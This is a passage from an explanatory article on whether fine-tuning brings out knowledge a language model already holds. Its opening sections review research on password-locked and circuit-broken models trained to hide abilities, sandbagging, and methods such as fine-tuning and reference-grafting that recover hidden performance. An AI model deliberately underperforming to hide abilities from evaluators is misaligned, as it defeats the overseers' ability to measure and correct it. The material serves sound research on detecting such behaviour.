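On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. A model can't learn to solve thousands of other programming problems from one program, so it must have mainly learned which of its two ways of answering to use. The result slightly overstates the recovery, because the team trained on the example 256 to 1,024 times and chose the number of repetitions that gave the best test score.

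Recovering the hidden ability on MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a multiple-choice letter and is harder to memorize. Each letter provides 2 bits, so 300 answers provide only 600 bits.

Fine-tuning on 512 examples from one group of subjects, such as law and business, also improved the model's answers on the other subjects. This usually worked about as well as training on all subjects, although the results on MMLU varied by subject. It worked even when each group had its own password. Law questions contain almost no biology, so this applies the held-out test for elicitation to a model that the researchers know had the ability.

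Poor demonstrations limited the gain, however many there were. When the examples came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own score with the password. It had partly learned to imitate the weaker model's mistakes. Good demonstrations could also fall short. In a task that involved explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, fine-tuning on reference explanations left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well. Fine-tuning on examples from the strong model used to create the lock closed nearly all of that gap.

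Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four main tasks even when the team fine-tuned the locked model on answers from the weak model it was already imitating. These examples showed no better way of answering, so further training alone can apparently recover some of the hidden ability. Good demonstrations had a much larger effect.

The team also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to check answers but no demonstrations. In programming, it recovered most of the hidden ability if the locked model sometimes solved a problem without the password. In mathematics, a model locked to imitate Pythia-1B produced so few correct solutions that training had little to reinforce.

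### Locks that resist some methods

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several ways of bringing out hidden abilities. It also introduced a harder test that adds "circuit-breaking" to a password-locked model, which is extra training that disrupts the model's hidden states when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting worked in Hofstätter and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, while only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states, failed.

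Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found that the best method for eliciting a hidden ability depends on how it was locked (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*). They tested four Mistral models of the types used in *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives each model's accuracy without the password.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
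|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |

On the two password-locked models, putting five solved examples in the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning. Perhaps the prompts used to create the lock contained no solved examples, and a prompt with five was different enough that the lock did not apply. To prevent this on MMLU, Greenblatt and colleagues included a solved example in the prompts they used for locking.

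Niyigaba and colleagues used the same number of demonstrations but trained a much smaller set of parameters in selected parts of the model, and reached about 52% on both password-locked models. This shows that the demonstrations were not the problem, and that an evaluator who had tried only ordinary fine-tuning would have badly underestimated the models' abilities.

Le and colleagues brought out hidden abilities without training any weights. Their method, reference-grafting, changes some of the hidden states while the model runs. They tested it on eleven password-locked models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using school science questions. Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between scores with and without the password, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password.

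Grafting makes the same change for every question, so the change can't contain the answers. Grafting is therefore better evidence than fine-tuning that the lock had left the knowledge intact, because fine-tuning could in principle have retaught some of the science. The method needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, and these may be hard to get from a model that hides an ability for unknown reasons. Le and colleagues did not test any model that had come to hide an ability on its own. Grafting can also fail on simple locks, as *Activation Flow* (2026) reports for two password-locked models.

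On the circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built, grafting lowered the score and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. With the password, these models were still within four percentage points of their original accuracy, so an ability can be almost fully present even when both methods recover little or none of it.

A multiple-choice score can also make elicitation look more successful than it is. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues scored only the probabilities of the answer letters. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%.

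### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

In these experiments, researchers deliberately trained models to hide an ability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether ordinary fine-tuning also leaves old abilities intact when it changes a model's behavior. They used tasks simple enough that they knew what each model had learned.

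In the main experiment, a transformer with six layers and about 3 million weights learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, in some runs using only strings with exactly one more b than a. A model can solve all of these by counting the a's and adding one. That method correctly gives 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also gives 5 for a string with four a's and nine b's. The fine-tuned models made this error if their pretraining had rarely included counting b's. The researchers call the added step a "wrapper", a small change on top of an ability that still works.

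The researchers used pruning, which removes parts of a network, to test whether the old ability was still there. They estimated how much removing each neuron would reduce the model's error in counting a's, then set the neurons with the largest estimated reductions to zero. Removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's and made the model worse at counting b's. Removing so few neurons could hardly have rebuilt the ability to count a's if fine-tuning had erased it.

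The team also trained a linear probe on each layer's hidden states to predict the number of a's. In most cases the probe did about as well on the fine-tuned model as on the original, so the fine-tuned model was still computing the count even though it no longer output it.

Finally, Jain and colleagues trained the model to count a's again. When pretraining had included plenty of b's, the ability returned within 100 to 1,000 training steps. In the hardest case it took about 3,000 steps, only a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a control model that had originally learned to count only b's.

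A test with children's stories shows why the speed of learning can reveal more than the scores before and after training. Researchers trained models with 91 million weights to write stories on request, then fine-tuned them to stop writing stories with a twist. They then trained these models on twists again and compared the effect with that of the same training on a control model that had never seen a twist. In the version below, the earlier fine-tuning had paired requests for a twist with stories that lacked one.

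| Steps of training on twists | Stories with a twist, ability hidden by fine-tuning | Stories with a twist, never in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Both models started at 12% and finished at similar levels, but the first learned much faster. Most of the percentages in the full results are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each rests on very few stories, so small differences mean little. Similarly, the loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps in the models that once had the ability, and never fell as far in the controls.

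The wrapper result doesn't rule out learning during fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues used learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, and their data contained a shortcut that made a wrapper an easy solution. At the higher of these rates, the probes sometimes detected less of the old ability. When the data had no perfect shortcut, models fine-tuned at that rate also learned to count b's, even if they had seen few examples in pretraining.

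### Facts that fine-tuning can't extract

Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out facts that a model has certainly stored. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li pretrained models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half, so a right answer had to come from the biographies or a lucky guess.

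The models had learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, but whether they could answer questions about them depended on how the facts appeared in the pretraining data.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Right answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
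| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

The models that had seen one biography per person failed with every fine-tuning setting the team tried, including full fine-tuning and many versions of LoRA. A larger model, with 682 million weights and trained on 1,350 passes through the biographies, also did very badly on questions about held-out people. With full fine-tuning, it learned to answer nearly all its training questions, so it had no trouble with the question format.

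Allen-Zhu and Li used probes on the last layer's hidden states to find out why. One of their invented people, Anya Briar Forger, worked for Meta. In models trained on one biography per person, a probe on the hidden state just after a person's name predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time, close to what it would get by always choosing the most common employer. A probe on the hidden state just before the employer's name ("Meta" in Forger's biography) was right nearly every time.

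The model had apparently learned that someone with Anya's birth date, university and subject works for Meta, without linking the employer directly to her. A question that gives only her name lacks the details needed to retrieve the answer. The model did better on birth dates, getting 33% right, presumably because they always came straight after the name. When the biographies varied in wording and order, the probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly from the name.

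The stored facts may still have been accessible in another way. A model that can recite the whole biography could presumably do so before answering, and then find the employer in its own text. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models to answer directly, so they did not test this.

Fine-tuning can sometimes make facts learned by rote accessible. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), language models learned 100 facts for each of five relations, with a special token in place of an ordinary sentence. After fine-tuning on natural questions about half the facts, the models could answer questions about the other half, even in other languages. This may be compatible with the single-biography result, because the special token gave the models little to link a fact to except its subject, while the biographies let them link it to other details instead.

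### Improvement that appears only after fine-tuning

The biography experiments varied the text that models saw in pretraining, while Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, varied the amount of pretraining. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining, each on the same tasks with 6,000 examples per task. They tested every copy before and after fine-tuning, with four solved examples in the prompt.

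On some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, the base model improved during pretraining and fine-tuning added nothing. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining, but later checkpoints did better than earlier ones after fine-tuning. This improvement levelled off after about 424,000 pretraining steps.

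Each copy was fine-tuned on the same data, so the difference between copies must come from pretraining. Sun and Dredze conclude that the model had been improving at the task but could not express the improvement without fine-tuning. Further pretraining may instead have made the model better at learning the task from 6,000 examples, without giving it a finished ability to compare sentences. The scores are consistent with both explanations. The number of passes through the fine-tuning data was also fixed, so a later copy might have scored higher partly because it learned faster. Sun and Dredze could run the comparison only on this small model.

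### Whether ordinary hidden knowledge behaves like a lock

None of these experiments trained only the top layers. Greenblatt and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Sun and Dredze trained all the weights, while Allen-Zhu and Li used both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Jain and colleagues often found the wrapper in the second half of the model, where training the top layers could plausibly change it. Top-layer training would probably fail on a lock that stops the lower layers from computing the answer. It would also probably not extract the facts in the single biographies, since training every layer did not.

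A password lock may also be easier to remove than whatever keeps an ordinary model from showing an ability. The lock can be a single rule, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, whereas an ordinary model's reasons for failing may vary with the context. The training that creates the lock also gives the model practice at the hidden task, which may make good answers easier to bring out than in a base model.

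Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with small models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. They locked some models from the start of training and others only after the models had learned the task normally. Unlocking the models that were locked from the start took two to four times as many examples, although the number was still small.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one correct demonstration fully restored the performance of every password-locked model. The paper similarly warns that models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, because of their own reasoning might be harder to unlock. It also found that looking for unusually large gains after training could produce false alarms, presumably because training can also teach a model the task.

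Some ordinary failures resemble a password lock. For example, a strong preference for the letter A is a simple rule that hides a model's knowledge of the right option, and a small change can remove that preference. A fact that a model has seen in only one wording may be more like Anya's employer, and fine-tuning on other facts may never bring it out. The same model can presumably have both kinds of failure. Well-known facts appear in many wordings in pretraining text, so fine-tuning should bring them out more easily than rare ones.

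Even deliberately hidden abilities are hidden in different ways. Le and colleagues compared models told in the prompt to answer badly with models trained to do so. A graft made from the prompted models recovered about 0% of the gap when applied to the trained ones, although grafts made for each kind separately recovered nearly all of it. A method's success on password-locked models is therefore a poor guide to how much ability it can bring out of an ordinary base model.

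## Training on facts the model knows and facts it lacks

Researchers can test how ordinary knowledge responds to fine-tuning even when they don't know exactly what was in a model's pretraining data. They ask the base model about each fact, sort the facts by how often it answers correctly, and fine-tune copies of the model on different groups. If fine-tuning mainly gives access to old knowledge, a model should quickly learn to state facts it sometimes gets right and take much longer to learn facts it lacks.

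### Sorting facts by what the base model can produce

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed a sorting method that later studies have adopted. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, short questions about people, places and works. They put each question into ten prompts with four solved examples each, and for every prompt recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

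| Group | What the base model does | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

The weakly known group probably contains some lucky guesses. When the model was asked what work Scott McGrew does, its most probable answers included film director and actor, but some random samples gave the right answer, journalist. A model that knew nothing about McGrew and only guessed common jobs could easily name the right one at least once in 160 samples.

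The unknown group looks more reliable, because after fine-tuning on other facts, the model never got more than 3.2% of the unknown test facts right, whichever group it had trained on.

### New facts take longer and cause errors

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on facts outside the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown facts out of the training data made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the training data, and the unknown facts had lowered its test accuracy.

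A simple equation fits these results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set that is known facts the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. If the model learns unknown facts that make up another 10% of the training set, its test accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of fact that the training data didn't cover. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could cause errors about who founded a company.

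The choice of known facts also affected test accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on only one group of facts, at the best point in training.

| Training facts | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown | All test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% | 43.6% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 59.2% | 8.6% | 0.4% | 39.2% |
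| Unknown | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 37.5% |

Even the model trained only on unknown facts answered nearly all the highly known questions, so any of these training sets could teach the answer format. The largest difference was on facts the base model got right only sometimes, where training on other facts of this kind beat training on unknown facts by 17 points. None of the test facts were in the training data, so this is good evidence that training can improve access to old knowledge. It also counts against the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style, because all four models answered in the right style but used their knowledge to different degrees.

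The same year, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan reported in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that fine-tuning on well-known facts made models more accurate than fine-tuning on obscure ones.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They sorted facts about places into five levels, from facts the base model never completed correctly to those it got right more than 75% of the time. Llama 3 8B averaged 57.5% accuracy across the five levels of test facts after training on 1,920 facts from the middle level, but 45.5% after training on the same number of facts it had never completed correctly. The models did best with 240 training facts and often did worse with more.

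### Why a new fact can disturb an old one

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that learning unknown facts teaches a model the habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that new facts interfere with old ones about similar names. They taught a model with 1.5 billion weights which countries many invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If the habit were the cause, both kinds of name should lead to the same damage, because in both cases training rewards answers that pretraining can't support.

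The damage differed greatly. The table also shows two intermediate kinds of name, each after training on 10,000 invented places. Similarity is measured between the base model's final hidden states for the invented names and those for real cities.

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic names with two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
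| Realistic names with one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million places, the loss was 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for codes. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which learning a fact about one name changes the scores for another in proportion to the overlap of their hidden states:

$$\text{change in the old fact's scores} \;\propto\; h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{old}}$$

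The same rule applies to the earlier example of training on Canberra, where the overlap corrected the answer for Istanbul. Here, the overlap can push Milan towards Greece. But interference doesn't obviously explain why learning about locations caused errors about founders, because this experiment used only facts about which country a place is in. A bad habit may be part of the cause in Gekhman and colleagues' results.

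Training on well-known facts can also reduce accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on highly known facts, accuracy on weakly known facts outside the training data fell from around 16% to 4% or 5%. Fine-tuning can therefore hide latent knowledge as well as bring it out, and a benchmark score measures only the net effect.

### Half-known facts are the fastest to learn

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured how quickly fine-tuning made latent facts reliable. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with LoRA in every layer, on 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms. They tested the model after every epoch, or pass through the training data. They counted a term's identifier as latent if the model gave it at least once in 50 samples. Before fine-tuning, the model got 2.8% of the identifiers right.

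| | Latent facts | Facts with no sign of latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 21.1% per epoch, at epoch 2 | 9.7% per epoch, at epoch 4 |
| Average time until the first right answer | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

Within the latent group, facts that the base model gave in at least 10% of samples took an average of one epoch to learn, while the rest took 3.4. Latent facts might also be easier to learn because they are common in medical texts, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often the terms and identifiers appear in papers and disease annotations. They still found that the model learned latent facts about 2.7 times as fast.

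The model could also learn most of the facts it had shown no sign of knowing, which is about as clear an example of teaching a model new facts as experiments on ordinary models provide. The base model had not produced any of these identifiers in 50 attempts. It might have produced some in 5,000, but it learned them slowly, which suggests that it mostly had to get them from the training data.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, which describes the functions of genes, and tested it on 379 others that the base model had got wrong. The model got only 22 of these (5.8%) right at any point in 20 epochs. Most of the 22 were among the 40 or so terms for which the model had latent knowledge, and almost none of the other 338 improved. This is what we would expect for arbitrary codes, given the argument from held-out facts.

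The 5.8% probably overstates the benefit, because a term counted if the answer was right after any of the 20 epochs, even if it was wrong again later. Of 43 identifiers the base model had right, 24 went wrong at some point, and at least half of those were for terms outside the training data. The net gain on those terms may have been close to zero.

### New facts built on old ones

These experiments treat each fact as either known or unknown, but a model can also use an old fact to learn a new one. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took a relation that models learn in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned a random animal to each answer. Europe might get the crab and Asia the zebra. They then fine-tuned models on sentences such as "The emblem of Italy shows the crab", which they presented as details from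 a fictional novel. The training data never mentioned continents or explained the rule.

Mehri and Schütze test whether a model trained to associate Paris with the crab also answers "crab" for Munich. They assigned the animals at random, so the model can't have read the answer in pretraining, and the fine-tuning data contain nothing about Munich. The model has to combine the new labels with what it learned about both cities in pretraining.

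Mehri and Schütze tested 70 relations on 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Each relation had at least five possible answers, and each answer was correct for at least four subjects, such as places, in the training data and one outside it. They trained all the weights for 20 epochs on four wordings of every fact and tested with a fifth. Every model learned all its training facts, but performance on new subjects, such as Munich, varied greatly between relations.

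To explain this variation, they measured two properties of each relation in the base model. One was recall, the model's accuracy on the original question, such as which continent Paris is in. The other was how easily a linear probe could read the answer from the hidden state of the subject's name. They compressed each hidden state to 16 numbers $z$ and trained the probe to predict the answer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Bz + c)$$

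For five continents, $B$ and $c$ contain only 85 numbers, so the probe can do little more than read out a pattern that is already there. Mehri and Schütze chose the best layer using a separate part of the data, then scored the probe on subjects it had not trained on.

The next table shows how closely each measure correlated with accuracy on new subjects after fine-tuning. The ranges cover the 11 models, and a correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

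| Measure in the base model | Correlation with accuracy on new subjects |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, adjusted for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, adjusted for recall, number of answers, number of training subjects and subject frequency | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, adjusted for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

A model can thus recall two relations equally well but build new facts on only one of them. Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if the model can build on them in this way, and "inert" if it can recall them but can't build on them in the task. When the researchers repeated the experiment on one model with labels from 13 other categories, such as artifacts, instead of animals, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

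The errors followed the same pattern. If a model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has effectively placed Munich in Asia. The wrong answer was among the probe's top three for that subject in 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% after the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. It was among the base model's top three in 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Fine-tuning therefore seems to build on the pattern that the probe detects, although most errors remain unexplained.

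In this experiment, each right answer about a new subject combines an assignment learned in fine-tuning with a fact learned in pretraining. For a relation with five answers, there are about 170 billion ways to assign them five of the 179 animals, so learning the assignment takes about 37 bits. The model can then label any number of places without more training data, because it learned their continents in pretraining. On a test of the emblems, the base model would score at about chance and the fine-tuned model far above it. That gap would not mean that fine-tuning had taught the model where Munich is, or that the base model had known Munich's emblem.

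The result is a correlation, since the researchers didn't change how readable any relation was and then retrain the model. They also trained every layer. Training only the top layers should work well for relations whose answers are already easy to read from the hidden states entering those layers, but no one has tested this with relabeled facts.

### Covering the phrasings, not every fact

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) proves when fine-tuning on some facts helps with others, using a single-layer transformer because it is simple enough to analyze. In pretraining, each fact appears in one or more phrasings, such as "was born in", "comes from" or "hails from", and the model learns to produce the answer from the subject and the phrase together. The later questions contain the subject and a question format but none of these phrases,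 so at first the model can't use what it has stored.

Fine-tuning fixes this by linking the question format to the stored phrases. A training question about someone the pretraining text described with "comes from" and "hails from" strengthens the link to both phrases. The model can then answer questions about other people whose birthplaces it learned through those phrases, even if they are not in the fine-tuning data. It may still be unable to recall a birthplace it has seen only with "is a native of" until it trains on a question about someone described with that phrase.

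Suppose there are $R$ phrasings, each fact in the fine-tuning data appeared in $K$ of them during pretraining, and there are $n$ such facts. Under certain conditions, including an $n$ that is large enough compared with $R$, Xu and Chen prove that with high probability

$$\text{error on other facts} \;\le\; R\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{nK^2}{2R^2}\right)$$

If there are 20 phrasings and each fact appeared in five of them, 200 training questions lower the upper limit on the error to 3.9%. If each fact had appeared in only one phrasing, it would take 5,000 questions to reach the same limit. Xu and Chen also prove that if $nK/R$ is too small, a substantial share of the stored facts can stay inaccessible. They call the phrasings "relations", but the phrasings are different ways of expressing one relation. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training a model on questions about birthplaces helps it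 answer questions about employers.

Larger models showed the same general trends. When Xu and Chen pretrained GPT-2 on films and their directors, its accuracy on directors outside the fine-tuning data rose with both the number of phrasings and the number of training questions. Llama 3.2 1B answered 26.4% of questions about capitals correctly after fine-tuning on places with many Wikipedia page views, and 20.9% after fine-tuning on places with few.

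The theorem doesn't fully explain the results with invented biographies, where fine-tuning on 50,000 people failed to bring out facts about the others when each had only one biography. With 50 phrasings, the formula would put the error below 1%. The simplified model has no other personal details to link to a fact by mistake, which was apparently the problem in the biographies.

### Whether the top layers can store new facts

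Top-layer training can add new facts as well as bring out old ones. The best evidence comes from model editing, in which researchers change what a model answers about particular facts. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one layer, or part of one, at a time on 1,000 facts. They tried 160 locations in Llama 3 8B and repeated the test in a Mistral and a Qwen model of similar size. After training on nearly any part of any layer, the models gave almost all the new answers.

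Depth mattered more for reworded questions. Accuracy on these was highest for facts stored in the early layers, around layers 3 to 8. It dropped in the middle layers, reached a second, lower peak around layers 20 to 25, and then fell towards the output. So the last few layers can store a new fact, but the model is less likely to use it when a question is worded differently. An increase on reworded questions is therefore somewhat better evidence of old knowledge than an increase on questions worded exactly as in training, though it is far from proof.

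Earlier editing studies concluded that fine-tuning was a poor way to add facts. Yang and colleagues argue that it performed poorly mainly because those studies trained the model on each fact until it was memorized before moving on to the next, which overwrote the earlier ones. Switching one editing method to repeated passes over all the facts raised its success rate from 75% to nearly 100% in Llama 3 8B and from 41% to 100% in Mistral 7B. A failure to teach facts can therefore come from the training procedure rather than from the choice of which part of the model to train.

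The type of weights trained may matter as well as their depth. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, updating either only the attention weights or only the feed-forward weights in all layers.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known training facts right | Known facts outside the training data right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
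| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

With only the attention weights trained, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. Attention weights can store facts, however, since Yang and colleagues wrote facts into the attention weights of single layers. The two studies differ in the number of facts and in their training settings, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The experiment also suggests that researchers could check any kind of fine-tuning by including some facts the model doesn't know in the training data. If the model doesn't learn them, it is unlikely to have learned many other new facts from the same data.

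Training only the top layers also preserves facts stored in lower layers. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited the first of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers to insert false statements, such as that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. They then fine-tuned the model on unrelated data. Training all the layers erased many of these edits. When they trained only the layers past the fortieth, the edits survived about as well as the model's original knowledge.

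In a second test, Wen and Zhang put the edits in layer 10 and trained five neighboring layers at a time. The model forgot the most edits when those layers were centered on layer 10. Its original knowledge held up about equally well whichever layers they trained, perhaps because it isn't concentrated in any one of them. They used only 50 edits, and their result on forgetting doesn't show whether the top layers can learn new facts. It does suggest that top-layer training could sometimes beat full fine-tuning on a test of facts simply because the model forgets less.

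### Undoing most of the change

Fine-tuning also changes many weights that it doesn't need to change. Ye and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B with the base model and restored the original values of the weights that had changed most. Restoring 20% of the weights undid about 92% of the total change. The table gives accuracy on test facts about the same topics as the 1,920 training facts.

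| How often the base model got the training facts right | No weights reset | 20% reset | 40% reset | 60% reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.0% | 54.8% | 55.4% | 1.5% |
| Up to 25% of the time | 52.4% | 58.3% | 22.1% | 1.1% |
| 25% to 50% | 58.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| 50% to 75% | 57.7% | 58.9% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| More than 75% | 55.2% | 58.7% | 56.5% | 0.6% |

Undoing about nine tenths of the change from fine-tuning improved all five models, and it helped most after training on facts the base model had never got right. In other tests, undoing changes did not always help. For example, a model trained on only 240 of the best-known facts dropped from 54.0% to 46.5% when the researchers reset 20% of its weights.

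This fits the view that fine-tuning needs to change little to bring out old knowledge, but it is weaker evidence than results from training only a few parameters. After the reset, about 80% of the weights, more than 6 billion, could still differ from the base model. They could hold a lot of new information even if each changed only slightly.

The collapse at 60% probably happened because the mixture of old and new weights had stopped working as a language model. In a separate test, a model with 60% of its weights reset also scored zero on writing summaries and on GSM8K. The collapse doesn't show that the smallest changes contain the facts, because resetting every weight would restore the base model, which could already answer many of these questions.

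## Tests that look for the answer without training the model

Which of a model's right answers came from fine-tuning is hard to tell afterwards, so researchers have also looked for the answers in models before fine-tuning. If a model already holds the answer to a question, a later gain on that question is more likely to come from access to old knowledge. To find such answers, researchers have read hidden states, filled prompts with examples, sampled hundreds of answers per question and switched off parts of the model. With each method, they can wrongly conclude that a model knows something, either because the test supplied the answer or because the model guessed it.

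### Answers the model recognizes but never gives

The simplest way to read a model's middle layers is to apply its output projection to them. Lu and colleagues used this method to find English answers that Llama 3.2 3B then failed to translate. The method involves no training, so it can't learn the task, but it misses answers stored in a form that the output projection can't decode. A linear probe can find some of those because it learns from labeled hidden states.

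In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to test whether models know more facts than they state. They gave Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all in their instruction-tuned versions, about 1,700 questions each on who wrote a book, whom someone married, which company made a product and which record label represents a musician. These answers are hard to guess. The procedure was:

1. Record the model's most probable answer to each question, along with 1,000 random samples.
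2. Have another language model mark every answer right or wrong, and add the reference answer to the list if the model never gave it. This happened in 64% of questions, though in some of them the model had given the right answer in other words.
3. Train a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, using the hidden state that the model computes after reading a question together with a proposed answer. The training used 2,000 other questions that the model could answer, each with one right and one wrong answer.
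4. Calculate how often the probe ranks a right answer above a wrong one, and do the same for the model's own probabilities.

The team scored answers in three ways using the model's probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "correct" when they asked the model to judge the answer. The probe ranked answers better than the best of the three for every model and every kind of question, by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma.

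One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, presumably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked both right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones.

In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. In 9%, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it. If the probe had learned only to rank answers by how likely the model is to give them, it couldn't have produced the 9%, because it would have put an answer the model never gives near the bottom of the list. The probe could have learned to rank answers that way, since the right answers in its training data were the model's first choices. Partial knowledge might explain some of the 9%. For example, if the model can tell that a book's title is Finnish, the probe could rank the only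 Finnish author first even if the model hasn't stored who wrote the book.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the right answer. These models evidently encode many answers that they hardly ever produce. Gekhman and colleagues did not fine-tune them, so we don't know whether training the top layers would have made the models produce those answers.

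### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe learns from labeled examples, so it can learn a task that the model can't do. Suppose a hidden state contains the last digit of a number as ten values, one of them 1 and the rest 0. A linear probe can separate even numbers from odd ones, including numbers outside its training data, by giving a weight of +1 to the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and −1 to the others. The model stored only the digit, and the probe learned from its labels which digits are even.

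Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. A control task uses the same hidden states with random labels, so the model can't have represented the answer. In the example, a researcher would label each digit "red" or "blue" by tossing a coin. The probe would learn those labels just as well, so its success with even numbers is no evidence that the model represents evenness. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

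$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

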